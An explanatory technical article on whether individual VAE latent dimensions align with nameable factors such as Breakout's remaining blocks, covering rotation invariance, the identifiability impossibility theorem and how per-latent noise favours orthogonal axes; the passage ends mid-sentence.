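# Do individual latent dimensions of an autoencoder correspond to meaningful variables, such as the blocks left in Breakout?

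## Latent dimensions, factors of variation and the Breakout example

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the restored image resembles the original. Each number in the code is called a latent dimension, or latent. Nobody specifies what a latent should represent, but users often hope that one latent will track one thing they could name, because they could then read that thing's value from the code, or change it without changing the rest of the image.

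In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured blocks. To show people untrained in machine learning how game-playing programs behave, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose code is a probability distribution rather than a list of exact values, on frames from Breakout and four other games. They then drew each program's play as a path through the codes. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they write that a game's independent factors should ideally fall on separate "semantic dimensions", but that in real cases some dimensions acquire no meaning.

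Their Breakout example does not show whether a single latent corresponds to the number of remaining blocks. They say that the code captures this number, but they display the code with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the codes spread out most. Each direction is a weighted mix of all the latents, so the display cannot show what any one latent encodes. The evaluation does not answer the question either, because nine participants tried to match animations of play to the drawn paths, which tests the interface rather than the latents.

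### Encoder, decoder and bottleneck

The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation gives the standard frame as 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) used a smaller input of three layers of 48 by 80 pixels and compressed its 11,520 numbers into 30 latents. These latents form the bottleneck between the encoder and decoder. With one latent for every 384 input values, the network cannot copy every pixel, so training favours codes that exploit regularities in the pictures. For example, all the pixels of the paddle move together, so one number for its horizontal position can replace many pixel values.

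The reconstruction loss measures how far the restored image is from the original. In the simplest version, it is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. The loss depends only on these two images, not on how the code arranges its contents, so a low loss alone cannot show that any latent tracks a particular variable.

### The objective of a variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, whose encoder outputs two numbers for each latent, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program then samples a value for the latent by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh standard normal noise, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from these noisy values. The VAE also has a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each latent, independent of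 the others.

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z is the code, q(z|x) is the distribution the encoder produces for x, p(x|z) is the distribution over images the decoder produces from z, and p(z) is the prior. Takagi and colleagues minimise the same expression with the signs reversed.

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder assigns an image high probability given the codes sampled for it. If the decoder models pixel errors as normally distributed noise with fixed variance, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared error described above.

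The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. For one latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If a latent has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, its KL term is zero, but it carries no information about the image because the decoder receives pure noise. A latent that places a frame at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats to the KL term for that frame (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, point out that the average of this term is an upper limit on the information that the latents can transmit about each image. Encoding a latent more precisely increases the KL term, so training favors it only if the reconstruction improves enough to offset the increase.

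A latent dimension may have no nameable meaning because it carries no information. When the 2016 team led by Higgins trained a VAE with ten latents on simple two-dimensional shapes, five came to represent position, size and rotation, while the other five settled at the prior and were empty in this sense. A latent can also lack a nameable meaning because it mixes several factors. Takagi and colleagues do not say which kind they found. The difference matters because an empty latent is harmless, while a mixed one means that some named quantity is not isolated in a single latent.

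The coefficient β sets how heavily the KL term counts. Setting β to 0 removes the pull toward the prior, and setting it to 1 gives the original VAE objective. Values above 1 give the β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed in *β-VAE* as a way to obtain disentangled codes, in which separate factors sit on separate latents. Reconstructions are usually blurrier as a result, because less information gets through. The 2017 paper used β = 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. The effect of a given β depends on the size of the image and of the code, so the 2016 paper rescales β by both before comparing models.

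### Latent traversal

Researchers usually find out what a latent does by changing it and looking at the result. They encode one image, then vary one latent in small steps while holding the others at their inferred values. They run the decoder at each step and lay the resulting pictures side by side. Burgess and colleagues vary each latent from −3 to 3, which covers 99.7% of the prior. If a latent in a Breakout model tracked only the remaining blocks, the pictures would show the wall filling up or emptying while the paddle and the ball stayed put. If the paddle also moved, the latent would be mixing two factors.

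The same authors tried this on images of a single bright blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1 the model spread these two factors over four latents. Most small steps moved the blob slightly, but at some points it jumped, or two blobs appeared. With β = 150 the model used two latents, and small steps moved the blob smoothly everywhere.

Researchers judge a traversal by eye, and the result depends on the starting image. A traversal shows how the decoder's output changes when a latent changes, but not whether the encoder changes that latent, and only that latent, when the factor changes. Burgess and colleagues checked the encoder by plotting the inferred mean of each latent for every position of the blob, which they could do because they had generated the images and knew the positions. Numerical scores are hard to compute when the factor values are unknown,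 and *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) still describes traversals as a widely used alternative.

### The variables of Breakout

A factor of variation is a nameable quantity that differs between inputs, so what counts as a factor depends on the data. The ball in ordinary Breakout never changes colour, so no latent could track its colour there. *JAXtari* (2026), a research version of the Atari games, has options to change the colour of the ball and blocks and the width of the paddle. A dataset that mixed these settings would contain factors that ordinary frames lack.

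Most research uses the version of Breakout that Atari released for its 2600 home console in 1978, which has six rows of blocks instead of the arcade original's eight. Under Atari's published rules, a player has five balls, which researchers call lives, and tries to clear two walls in succession for a maximum of 864 points.

Atari doesn't state the number of blocks, but the scoring implies it. Each wall is worth 432 points, half of 864, and *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) reports the same total for the six rows. One block from each row adds up to 7 + 7 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 24 points. If the rows are equally long, each has 432 / 24 = 18 blocks, and a full wall has 108.

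| Rows | Points per block | Blocks | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 7 | 36 | 252 |
| Yellow and green | 4 | 36 | 144 |
| Aqua and blue | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Whole wall | | 108 | 432 |

The paddle's position and the ball's two coordinates are effectively continuous, although the screen rounds them to whole pixels. The ball also has a speed and a direction, but a single frame does not show these, so an encoder that receives one frame at a time cannot represent them directly. Lives, score and remaining blocks are counts.

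The wall is a set of 108 yes-or-no variables, one for each block. Together they determine the number of remaining blocks, but many different walls have the same number. Fifty-four blocks could stand in about 2.5 × 10³¹ arrangements, though play reaches only a small part of these because the ball meets the lowest rows first. So even a latent that tracked the count perfectly would not give the decoder enough information to draw the wall.

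While the first wall stands, the arrangement of its blocks also determines the score, which is 432 minus the total point value of the blocks left. The number of blocks left does not determine the score by itself, and two players with the same score can have different numbers of blocks left. For example, a player who has removed six 1-point blocks has 6 points and 102 blocks left, while a player who has removed two 1-point blocks and the 4-point block behind them has 6 points and 105 blocks left.

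Other variables are not logically linked in this way but are still correlated in recorded play. A competent player keeps the paddle near the ball, and few lives and few blocks tend to remain late in a game. These factors therefore never vary independently in the frames used to train the encoder.

### What it means for a code to capture the blocks

Saying that a code "captures" the number of remaining blocks can mean at least three things. The number may be decodable, meaning that some function, however complicated, computes it from the whole code. It may lie along a straight direction, so that a fixed weighted sum of the latents is enough to compute it. Or it may be axis-aligned, meaning that a single latent varies with the number and little else.

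Researchers use several names for similar distinctions. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), modularity means that each latent encodes at most one factor, compactness means that each factor is encoded by a single latent, and explicitness means that a linear function can recover all the factors. A factor has its own latent only if both modularity and compactness hold. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) describes an implicit ranking by simplicity, in which reading one axis is simplest, followed by combining all dimensions linearly, then by anything nonlinear. *DCI-ES* (2022) treats ease of use as a matter of degree. It compares how well predictors of increasing capacity recover a factor, and considers this separately from the total information the code contains about that factor.

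Two factors are enough to show the difference. Let b be the number of remaining blocks and p the position of the paddle, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose for simplicity that the two are uncorrelated. One code stores them directly as (b, p). Another stores the same pair after a rotation by 45 degrees:

u = (b − p)/√2 and v = (b + p)/√2

Together, u and v determine both factors exactly, since b = (u + v)/√2 and p = (v − u)/√2. But neither u nor v alone identifies either factor. A frame with many blocks and the paddle on the right (b = 1, p = 1) has u = 0, and so does a frame with few blocks and the paddle on the left (b = −1, p = −1). The best linear prediction of b from u alone has an R² of 0.5, meaning it explains half of the variance. The same is true of v, while a weighted sum of the two reaches an R² of 1. In a traversal of u, the wall would fill up while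 the paddle moved to the left.

A third code could store the same point as its distance r from the origin and its angle θ. The number of blocks is then r · cos θ, which a nonlinear function can compute exactly but a weighted sum of r and θ cannot.

| Code | Blocks decodable | Along a straight direction | On a latent of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, p) | yes | yes | yes |
| (u, v), rotated by 45 degrees | yes | yes | no |
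| (r, θ), distance and angle | yes | no | no |

Trained models also produce codes that need a nonlinear readout. In the experiment on two-dimensional shapes, two latents appeared to encode the sine and cosine of the rotation angle. Together they determine the angle, up to the symmetry of the shape, but no weighted sum of them equals it.

How much the difference between (b, p) and (u, v) matters depends on how the code is used. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) notes that linearly independent factors are equally decodable under any rotation, but that aligning them with the axes helps people interpret the code. A program that takes a weighted sum of the latents can use either code equally well, but a person who wants a single latent for the number of blocks left needs (b, p).

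Checking that the latents are uncorrelated does not distinguish the two codes, because u and v are also uncorrelated whenever b and p are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The 2017 β-VAE paper makes the general point that methods such as PCA produce independent components that mostly do not align with the factors behind the data. Comparing the decoded frames does not distinguish the codes either, because a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same frames from (u, v) as the original decoder produces from (b, p).

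## Why reconstruction alone does not fix the axes

Suppose an autoencoder stores the number of remaining blocks b and the paddle position p on separate latents. A short calculation turns it into a second autoencoder that mixes the two, without changing a single pixel of any reconstruction. Write e for the encoder, d for the decoder and R for a rotation, which is a matrix whose transpose Rᵀ undoes it. The second autoencoder rotates the code after encoding and rotates it back before decoding:

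e′(x) = R e(x) and d′(z) = d(Rᵀz)

The new autoencoder reconstructs an image x as d′(e′(x)) = d(RᵀR e(x)) = d(e(x)), just as the first autoencoder does. If R rotates the code by 45 degrees, a frame with b = 1 and p = 1 gets the code (0, √2) instead of (1, 1). The new decoder turns (0, √2) back into (1, 1) and then draws the same frame as before. Both autoencoders therefore have the same reconstruction loss on every image.

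The second autoencoder needs no extra layers. Most encoders end with a layer that takes weighted sums, and most decoders begin with one. Multiplying the encoder's last weights by R and the decoder's first weights by Rᵀ gives networks of the same size and shape, so training could produce either version.

A plain autoencoder leaves even more freedom than this. Its decoder can undo multiplication of the latents by any invertible matrix, so one latent could hold b + p and the other p, or a latent could run from −1000 to 1000. A flexible enough decoder can also undo a nonlinear change, such as the switch to distance and angle. If training still ends with one latent for the blocks and another for the paddle, something other than the loss must be the cause, such as the network's structure, the optimiser or the data.

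### Why a Gaussian prior does not help

A VAE also has a prior, and this removes some of the freedom. A latent that runs from −1000 to 1000 is far from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the KL term penalises it. The KL term does not penalise rotation, however. For two latents the density of the usual prior is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance of the code from the origin, which rotation preserves. For the code (b, p) and its 45-degree rotation (u, v), the squares add up to the same total:

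u² + v² = (b − p)²/2 + (b + p)²/2 = b² + p²

The frame with b = 1 and p = 1 therefore has a prior density of about 0.059 under either code. If b and p are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so are u and v, and the prior fits both pairs equally well.

Statisticians encountered this problem long before autoencoders in factor analysis, which explains observed variables as weighted sums of a few hidden Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain the problem in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* by counting unknowns. Means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution. But n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, while a matrix that mixes n factors has n² unknown entries, so the data cannot determine them all. They add that VAEs have the same problem because they assume Gaussian latents.

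*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves that rotating the latent space also leaves the whole β-VAE objective unchanged. Suppose the encoder gives an image a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix S. For a rotation R, replace these with Rμ and RSRᵀ, and have the decoder apply Rᵀ to its input first. The reconstruction term stays the same. The KL term does too, because the encoder's distribution has been rotated about the origin and the prior is the same in every direction. Since neither term changes, the result holds for every β. In the paper's experiments on simple two-dimensional shapes, raising β with this prior did not improve disentanglement, although Higgins and colleagues (2017) had proposed larger values for that purpose.

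The proof assumes that the encoder can use any covariance matrix, but an ordinary VAE's encoder outputs one standard deviation per latent and no covariances. If the encoder is more certain about the blocks than about the paddle, say with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, then rotating by 45 degrees gives u and v a covariance of (0.01 − 0.25)/2 = −0.12, which this encoder cannot represent. More generally, according to *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020), the latents can be rotated freely only if they all have equal variances in the encoder's distribution. If the variances all differ, the latents can only be reordered or have their signs flipped. This restriction can make a trained VAE favour some axes even though its prior does not.

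### Factors that are not Gaussian

The factors in Breakout are not Gaussian, since the paddle, for instance, cannot leave the screen. If the decoder could only take weighted sums of the latents, this would help us find the original axes. Suppose b and p are independent and spread evenly between two limits, so that the frames fill a square when plotted by b and p. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the left and right corners, where u is extreme, v has to be close to zero, so u and v are no longer independent. We could then recover the original axes by turning the diamond until the two coordinates became independent again.

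This is the idea behind linear independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in a crowded room. Linear ICA recovers the signals up to their order and scale as long as at most one of them is Gaussian, according to the summary of the theory in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021).

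An autoencoder's decoder is nonlinear, though. A nonlinear map can turn the diamond back into an evenly filled square while leaving b and p mixed, so the test for independence no longer reveals the mixing.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such maps exist for any set of independent factors with a probability density. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more factors whose joint density is the product p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of the factors to itself, with these two properties:

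- ∂fᵢ(a)/∂aⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point a
- P(f(z) ≤ a) = P(z ≤ a) for every a

The first property means that changing any one factor changes every new variable. The second means that the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent of each other.

One process makes images from z. Another starts from ẑ = f(z), applies the inverse of f to recover z, and then continues in the same way. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a learning algorithm that receives only images gets the same input in either case. A code with one latent for each part of z mixes the parts of ẑ, and vice versa, so the learned code must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

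The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by the share of its distribution that lies below its value. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each result into the value that has the same share below it in a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the list of values by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The values remain independent and standard normal, but each now depends on every factor.
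4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which gives each variable back its original distribution.

Only step 3 combines different factors. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and the proof gives a formula that produces a different one for each number α between 0 and 0.5. If the factors are already standard normal, the other steps cancel out and f is multiplication by A.

When the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of the four steps has an effect. The table shows these steps for two Breakout frames with the paddle in the same place but different numbers of blocks. Here b and p are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and A is a rotation by 45 degrees.

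| | Frame with many blocks | Frame with fewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Factors (b, p) | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.90) |
| As normal values | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.28) |
| After the rotation | (0, 1.81) | (−0.91, 0.91) |
| Back between 0 and 1 | (0.50, 0.97) | (0.18, 0.82) |

The frames differ only in b, but both of the final numbers change. Over many frames, the final pairs fill the square as evenly as the original pairs did.

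Breakout does not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because the number of blocks is a count, which has no density, and is correlated with other factors in recorded play. These differences do little to fix the axes. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not independent, and Gresele and colleagues note that, for images sampled independently of each other, no prior on the latents alone is enough to identify the factors. A plain autoencoder's code can be rotated regardless of how the factors are distributed.

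### The older result in independent component analysis

Researchers in ICA had reached much the same conclusion two decades earlier. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the functions that mix the signals, and they constructed families of them. Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, describes the 1999 journal version as showing that the solution is highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure. The same article made the problem identifiable by strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

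Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti trace the argument back to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it defines a new variable as the probability, given x₁, that x₂ would fall below its observed value. In Breakout, one could collect all the frames with the paddle in a certain place and rank them by the number of blocks left, treating that number as continuous. Dividing each rank by the number of frames in the group gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, wherever the paddle is. This scaled rank is therefore independent of the paddle's position, even if the number of blocks is not.

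The same recipe works if the first variable is b + p, or any other mixture. It gives a second variable that is independent of the first, and the two together still determine b and p. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence an "absurd case", because any observed variable could count as one of the original signals if independence were the only test.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the 2019 theorem is a variation on a known result. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and say their new contribution is to explicitly construct two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other.

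### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no method can guarantee recovering the factors from unlabelled, independently sampled images for every process that might have made the images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this holds even with an infinite number of images, because z and ẑ produce the same distribution of images, not merely similar samples.

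A given method may still succeed on a given dataset. Locatello and colleagues conclude that this requires a method that favours some solutions over others, and data for which the favoured solutions match the factors people care about. In Breakout, the blocks and the paddle occupy different parts of the screen. A method that favoured latents with local effects would choose (b, p) over (u, v), because changing u alters both regions. The same preference would not help separate factors that affect the same pixels, such as an object's size and brightness.

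Mathieu and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute how far it applies to VAEs. A VAE's objective can score two processes differently even when they produce identical images, because the encoder adds noise to the code. The noise forces neighbouring codes to represent similar images, which favours smooth, simple maps. Mathieu and colleagues make an exception for the case above, where the prior is an isotropic Gaussian and the two codes differ by a rotation. This prior is standard, so their objection is weakest for the models people train most often.

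Other researchers have proved that the factors can be recovered under added assumptions. For example, Manring and Huang (2026) show in *Kinks vs. Smoothness* that recovery requires no labels if the factors' densities have sharp corners and the decoder is extremely smooth, though they concede that flexible networks can closely approximate the counterexamples.

### An experiment with more than 12,000 models

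Since the theorem leaves room for success in practice, Locatello and colleagues also tested how often existing methods succeed. They compared six methods, all VAEs with an extra or reweighted term in the objective. Two were β-VAE and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation of the latents, which measures how far they are from being independent. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between latents towards zero.

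The researchers trained each method at six strengths of its extra term, on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for every combination, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights. All the models had ten latents and the same network architecture. The datasets, none of which came from a video game, showed simple shapes, toy objects and cars. The researchers knew the factors behind every image, so they could compute six scores of disentanglement.

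The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Adding strength raised this by 22 percentage points to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. In many cases, a poor setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky seed. These results fit poorly with *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), which describes β-VAEs as consistently producing axis-aligned codes.

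A large spread would matter less if one could pick out the good models afterwards. The researchers looked for quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, and found no clear relation between these and the disentanglement scores. They then tried choosing the method and strength on a dataset with labels and carrying the choice over to another. In 10,000 trials, they compared a model with the chosen settings and a new seed against a model picked at random:

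- On the same dataset and the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials.
- On a randomly chosen dataset with the same score, the figure was 59.3%.
- With both the dataset and the score chosen at random, it was 54.9%, not far above a coin toss.

Good settings also don't help distinguish a good seed from a bad one. Someone who trained twenty VAEs on Breakout frames could not tell from their losses which, if any, had a latent dedicated to the blocks. They would need frames with known block counts. The team's later commentary mentions a 2019 proposal to select models by their stability, without labels, as worth exploring further.

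The study also tested whether a program needs fewer labelled examples to learn from disentangled codes, which is a practical reason for wanting them. For each model, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from the code, then divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This evidence is weaker than the rest because few of the models may have been disentangled enough to show a benefit, and the researchers advise caution. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, and reported that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

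### Why uncorrelated samples can have correlated means

Most of the six methods try to make the latents independent of each other, and the total correlation of the sampled codes did generally fall as the extra term grew stronger. But the total correlation of the encoder's means μ generally rose, except in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises covariances between the means directly. People who use a trained VAE usually take these means as the code, because they stay the same when the same input is encoded again. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports low total correlation in the samples and high total correlation in the means for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

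The formula for sampling, z = μ + σε, explains how both can be true. The noise ε is independent for each latent, so it adds nothing to the covariance between two latents i and j, but it does add to the variance of each:

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ) and Var(zᵢ) = Var(μᵢ) + E[σᵢ²]

Noise can make samples of two latents nearly uncorrelated even when their means are strongly correlated. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose the means of two latents each have a variance of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.9, so their covariance is 0.009. If independent noise adds a variance of 0.99 to each latent, the samples still have a covariance of 0.009, but each now has a variance of 1, so their correlation is only 0.009.

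These numbers are typical of latents that stay close to the prior and carry almost no information, which researchers call passive or collapsed. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2024) attributes the lower disentanglement of mean codes to such latents. This also explains the effect of giving the extra term more weight in a β-VAE, since a larger β makes more latents collapse.

Passive latents can mislead anyone who searches a code for the number of blocks. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, examined 180 trained models and found that collapsed latents often still carry readable information about the factors once their tiny variations are scaled up. Correlation ignores scale, so the mean of a passive latent could follow the number of blocks closely even though the decoder receives almost nothing but noise from it. Identifying the latent that stores the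 number of blocks therefore requires checking the variance of its mean as well as the correlation.

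## How a variational autoencoder comes to prefer some axes

The prior of a standard VAE stays the same however the code is rotated, but most encoders favor some axes because they add noise to each latent separately. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the axis alignment of trained VAEs to this separate noise. They assume that researchers adopted it to simplify computation, hence the "by Accident" in their title.

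### How separate noise makes some axes cheaper

Suppose the encoder gives a frame the mean code μ and adds noise ε, with standard deviation σⱼ for latent j. If the noise is small, it changes the decoded image by about Jε, where J is the decoder Jacobian. J has a row for each pixel and a column for each latent, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes with that latent. Column j, written cⱼ, shows how latent j changes the image, and its length ‖cⱼ‖ measures how strong that effect is.

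The noise raises the squared reconstruction error by an average of

E‖Jε‖² = σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + …

No term combines two latents, because their noises are independent and the products average to zero.

Less noise would reduce this error but increase the KL term. For a latent with little noise, the KL term is about ½(μⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1). Rotating the code leaves the sum of the μⱼ² unchanged, so two rotations have the same total KL term if the product of the σⱼ is the same in both.

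With two latents and a fixed product σ₁σ₂ = k, the error is smallest when σ₁‖c₁‖ = σ₂‖c₂‖, so a latent with a stronger effect on the image has less noise. The error is then 2k‖c₁‖‖c₂‖, so the best rotation minimizes ‖c₁‖‖c₂‖. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the columns and the angle φ between them, but not the area of the parallelogram they span, which is ‖c₁‖‖c₂‖ sin φ. The product of the lengths is therefore smallest when sin φ = 1, which means the columns are at right angles.

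Two columns are orthogonal (at right angles) if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding the products gives zero. Latents that change separate parts of the image always have orthogonal columns, and latents that change the same pixels can too, if the positive and negative products cancel.

In Breakout, the blocks b and the paddle position p affect different pixels, so their columns are orthogonal. Suppose the columns have lengths 3 and 1. The code (b, p) then has a noise error of 2k · 3 · 1 = 6k. In the code (u, v), rotated by 45 degrees, each column has a squared length of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the error is 2k · 5 = 10k. Both codes give the same reconstructions without noise, but (u, v) has a larger error with it. If both columns had length 2, the error would be 8k for either code. Noise therefore makes (b, p) the better code only if the effects of b and p differ in strength as well as being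 orthogonal.

Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with two latents and three pixels. Its noise error is 24.5, in units set by the KL term, and a 45-degree rotation raises it to 52.4. The decoder's original columns are not quite orthogonal. A rotation of about 5 degrees would make them orthogonal and lower the error from 24.5 to 23.2.

Their main theorem extends the argument to any number of latents and to nonlinear decoders. It minimises the error due to noise while holding fixed the KL term and the reconstruction from the noise-free means. In every solution, the decoder's Jacobian has orthogonal columns at the code of every image, whatever the value of β. But the theorem allows a different rotation for each image, whereas a real decoder is a single network that must work for all of them. The theorem also assumes that each latent either has little noise or carries no information.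 In the experiments, the simplified KL term based on this assumption came within 3% of the true one early in training and stayed there for at least 90% of the training time on every dataset.

### An exact relation, and its gaps

The derivation above replaces the decoder by a straight-line approximation near each code. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses an exact relation instead. Let σ², without a subscript, be the variance of the pixel noise that the decoder assumes, and let S be the covariance matrix of the encoder's distribution for one image. The best S satisfies

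S⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − H]

where I is the identity matrix and the average runs over the noisy codes for that image. The entries of JᵀJ are the pixel-by-pixel products of each pair of columns, added up, so the matrix is diagonal when the columns are orthogonal. H contains the decoder's second derivatives, weighted by the remaining reconstruction error at each pixel.

An encoder with separate noise for each latent dimension has a diagonal S. It can satisfy the relation only if the right-hand side is also diagonal, so training favours decoders that make it diagonal. However, the relation concerns an average over nearby codes, and nonzero off-diagonal entries in JᵀJ and H could cancel each other. It also does not constrain the decoder at codes the encoder never produces. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain the inconsistent disentanglement that Locatello and colleagues found in their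 12,600 models.

The relation also suggests why a larger β can help. Only the product βσ² matters, so raising β has the same effect as assuming more pixel noise. The encoder's distribution for each image widens, so the pressure towards orthogonal columns covers a larger region, and the regions of neighbouring images overlap more.

Orthogonal columns do not determine the factors by themselves. For example, the position of a round ball can be stored as two coordinates x and y, or as a distance r from the centre of the screen and an angle θ. Changing r moves the ball outwards and changing θ moves it at right angles to that, so their effects are orthogonal, as are those of x and y. Allen therefore also requires that the strength of a latent's effect not depend on the other latents. The pair (r, θ) fails this condition because the same change in θ moves the ball further when r is larger.

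Allen proves that, for a code with independent latents, the two conditions hold if and only if the distribution of decoded images splits into independent factors, one per latent. The latents then match the true factors up to order and sign if the real process also meets both conditions, the decoder reproduces that process's distribution, and a technical condition rules out ties between directions. A VAE with separate noise encourages the second condition only approximately.

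### Networks with and without separate noise

If separate noise causes the alignment, the alignment should disappear when the encoder can output any covariance matrix. Rolínek and colleagues compared such a "full-covariance" β-VAE with an ordinary one and with a plain autoencoder. They used dSprites, a standard collection of simple two-dimensional shapes, and two datasets they made by embedding a square in three or six dimensions, with its two sides as the factors.

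For each trained decoder, they measured how far the latents were from the axes that would make the columns orthogonal, with 0 meaning a perfect match. They also computed a disentanglement score from 0 to 1, based on how much more information the best latent carries about a factor than the second-best.

| | β-VAE, separate noise | β-VAE, full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
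| dSprites: distance from orthogonality | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| dSprites: disentanglement | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 | |
| Square, linear embedding: distance | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Square, linear embedding: disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 | |
| Square, nonlinear embedding: distance | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Square, nonlinear embedding: disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 | |

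The β-VAE with separate noise came closest to orthogonality on all three datasets, and reached it when the embedding was linear. On dSprites its disentanglement score was nearly three times that of the full-covariance model, but still only 0.33. The effect was also weak on photographs of handwritten digits, where an ordinary VAE's distance from orthogonality was 1.59, compared with 1.93 for the full-covariance model and 2.11 for a random decoder. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those closer to orthogonality had higher disentanglement scores. Differences in disentanglement between random seeds may therefore come partly from how close to orthogonal the columns become.

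Allen made a similar comparison on dSprites over a range of values of β, using ten latents for five known factors and averaging over five runs. With separate noise, disentanglement generally rose with β, and JᵀJ and H generally became more diagonal. With full covariance, neither disentanglement nor diagonality showed a clear trend. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single β, because removing the separate noise also removed the benefit of a larger β. As expected, JᵀJ became more clearly diagonal than H.

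On photographs of celebrities, the VAE with separate noise had a sharp divide between latents that affected the image and latents that did not. In the VAE with full covariance, the latents' influence on the image declined gradually from one to the next. The two models reconstructed the photographs about equally well, so the alignment did not obviously reduce image quality.

On dSprites, Allen found that a constant β of 1 gave good disentanglement but blurry images, while a constant β of 0.001 gave sharp images but poor disentanglement. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp images and good disentanglement.

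Allen also trained VAEs with linear encoders and decoders on Gaussian data, some with separate noise for each latent and others with full-covariance noise. Both kinds fitted the data, but only the models with separate noise aligned their latents with the independent components. These models learned noticeably more slowly than the others because their latents took time to align.

### The link to principal components

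PCA also chooses orthogonal directions, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. A linear autoencoder without noise finds the space spanned by the leading directions, but its latents can be any mixture of them.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that separate noise removes this freedom in a linear VAE. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction and uⱼ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, then the best decoder has the columns

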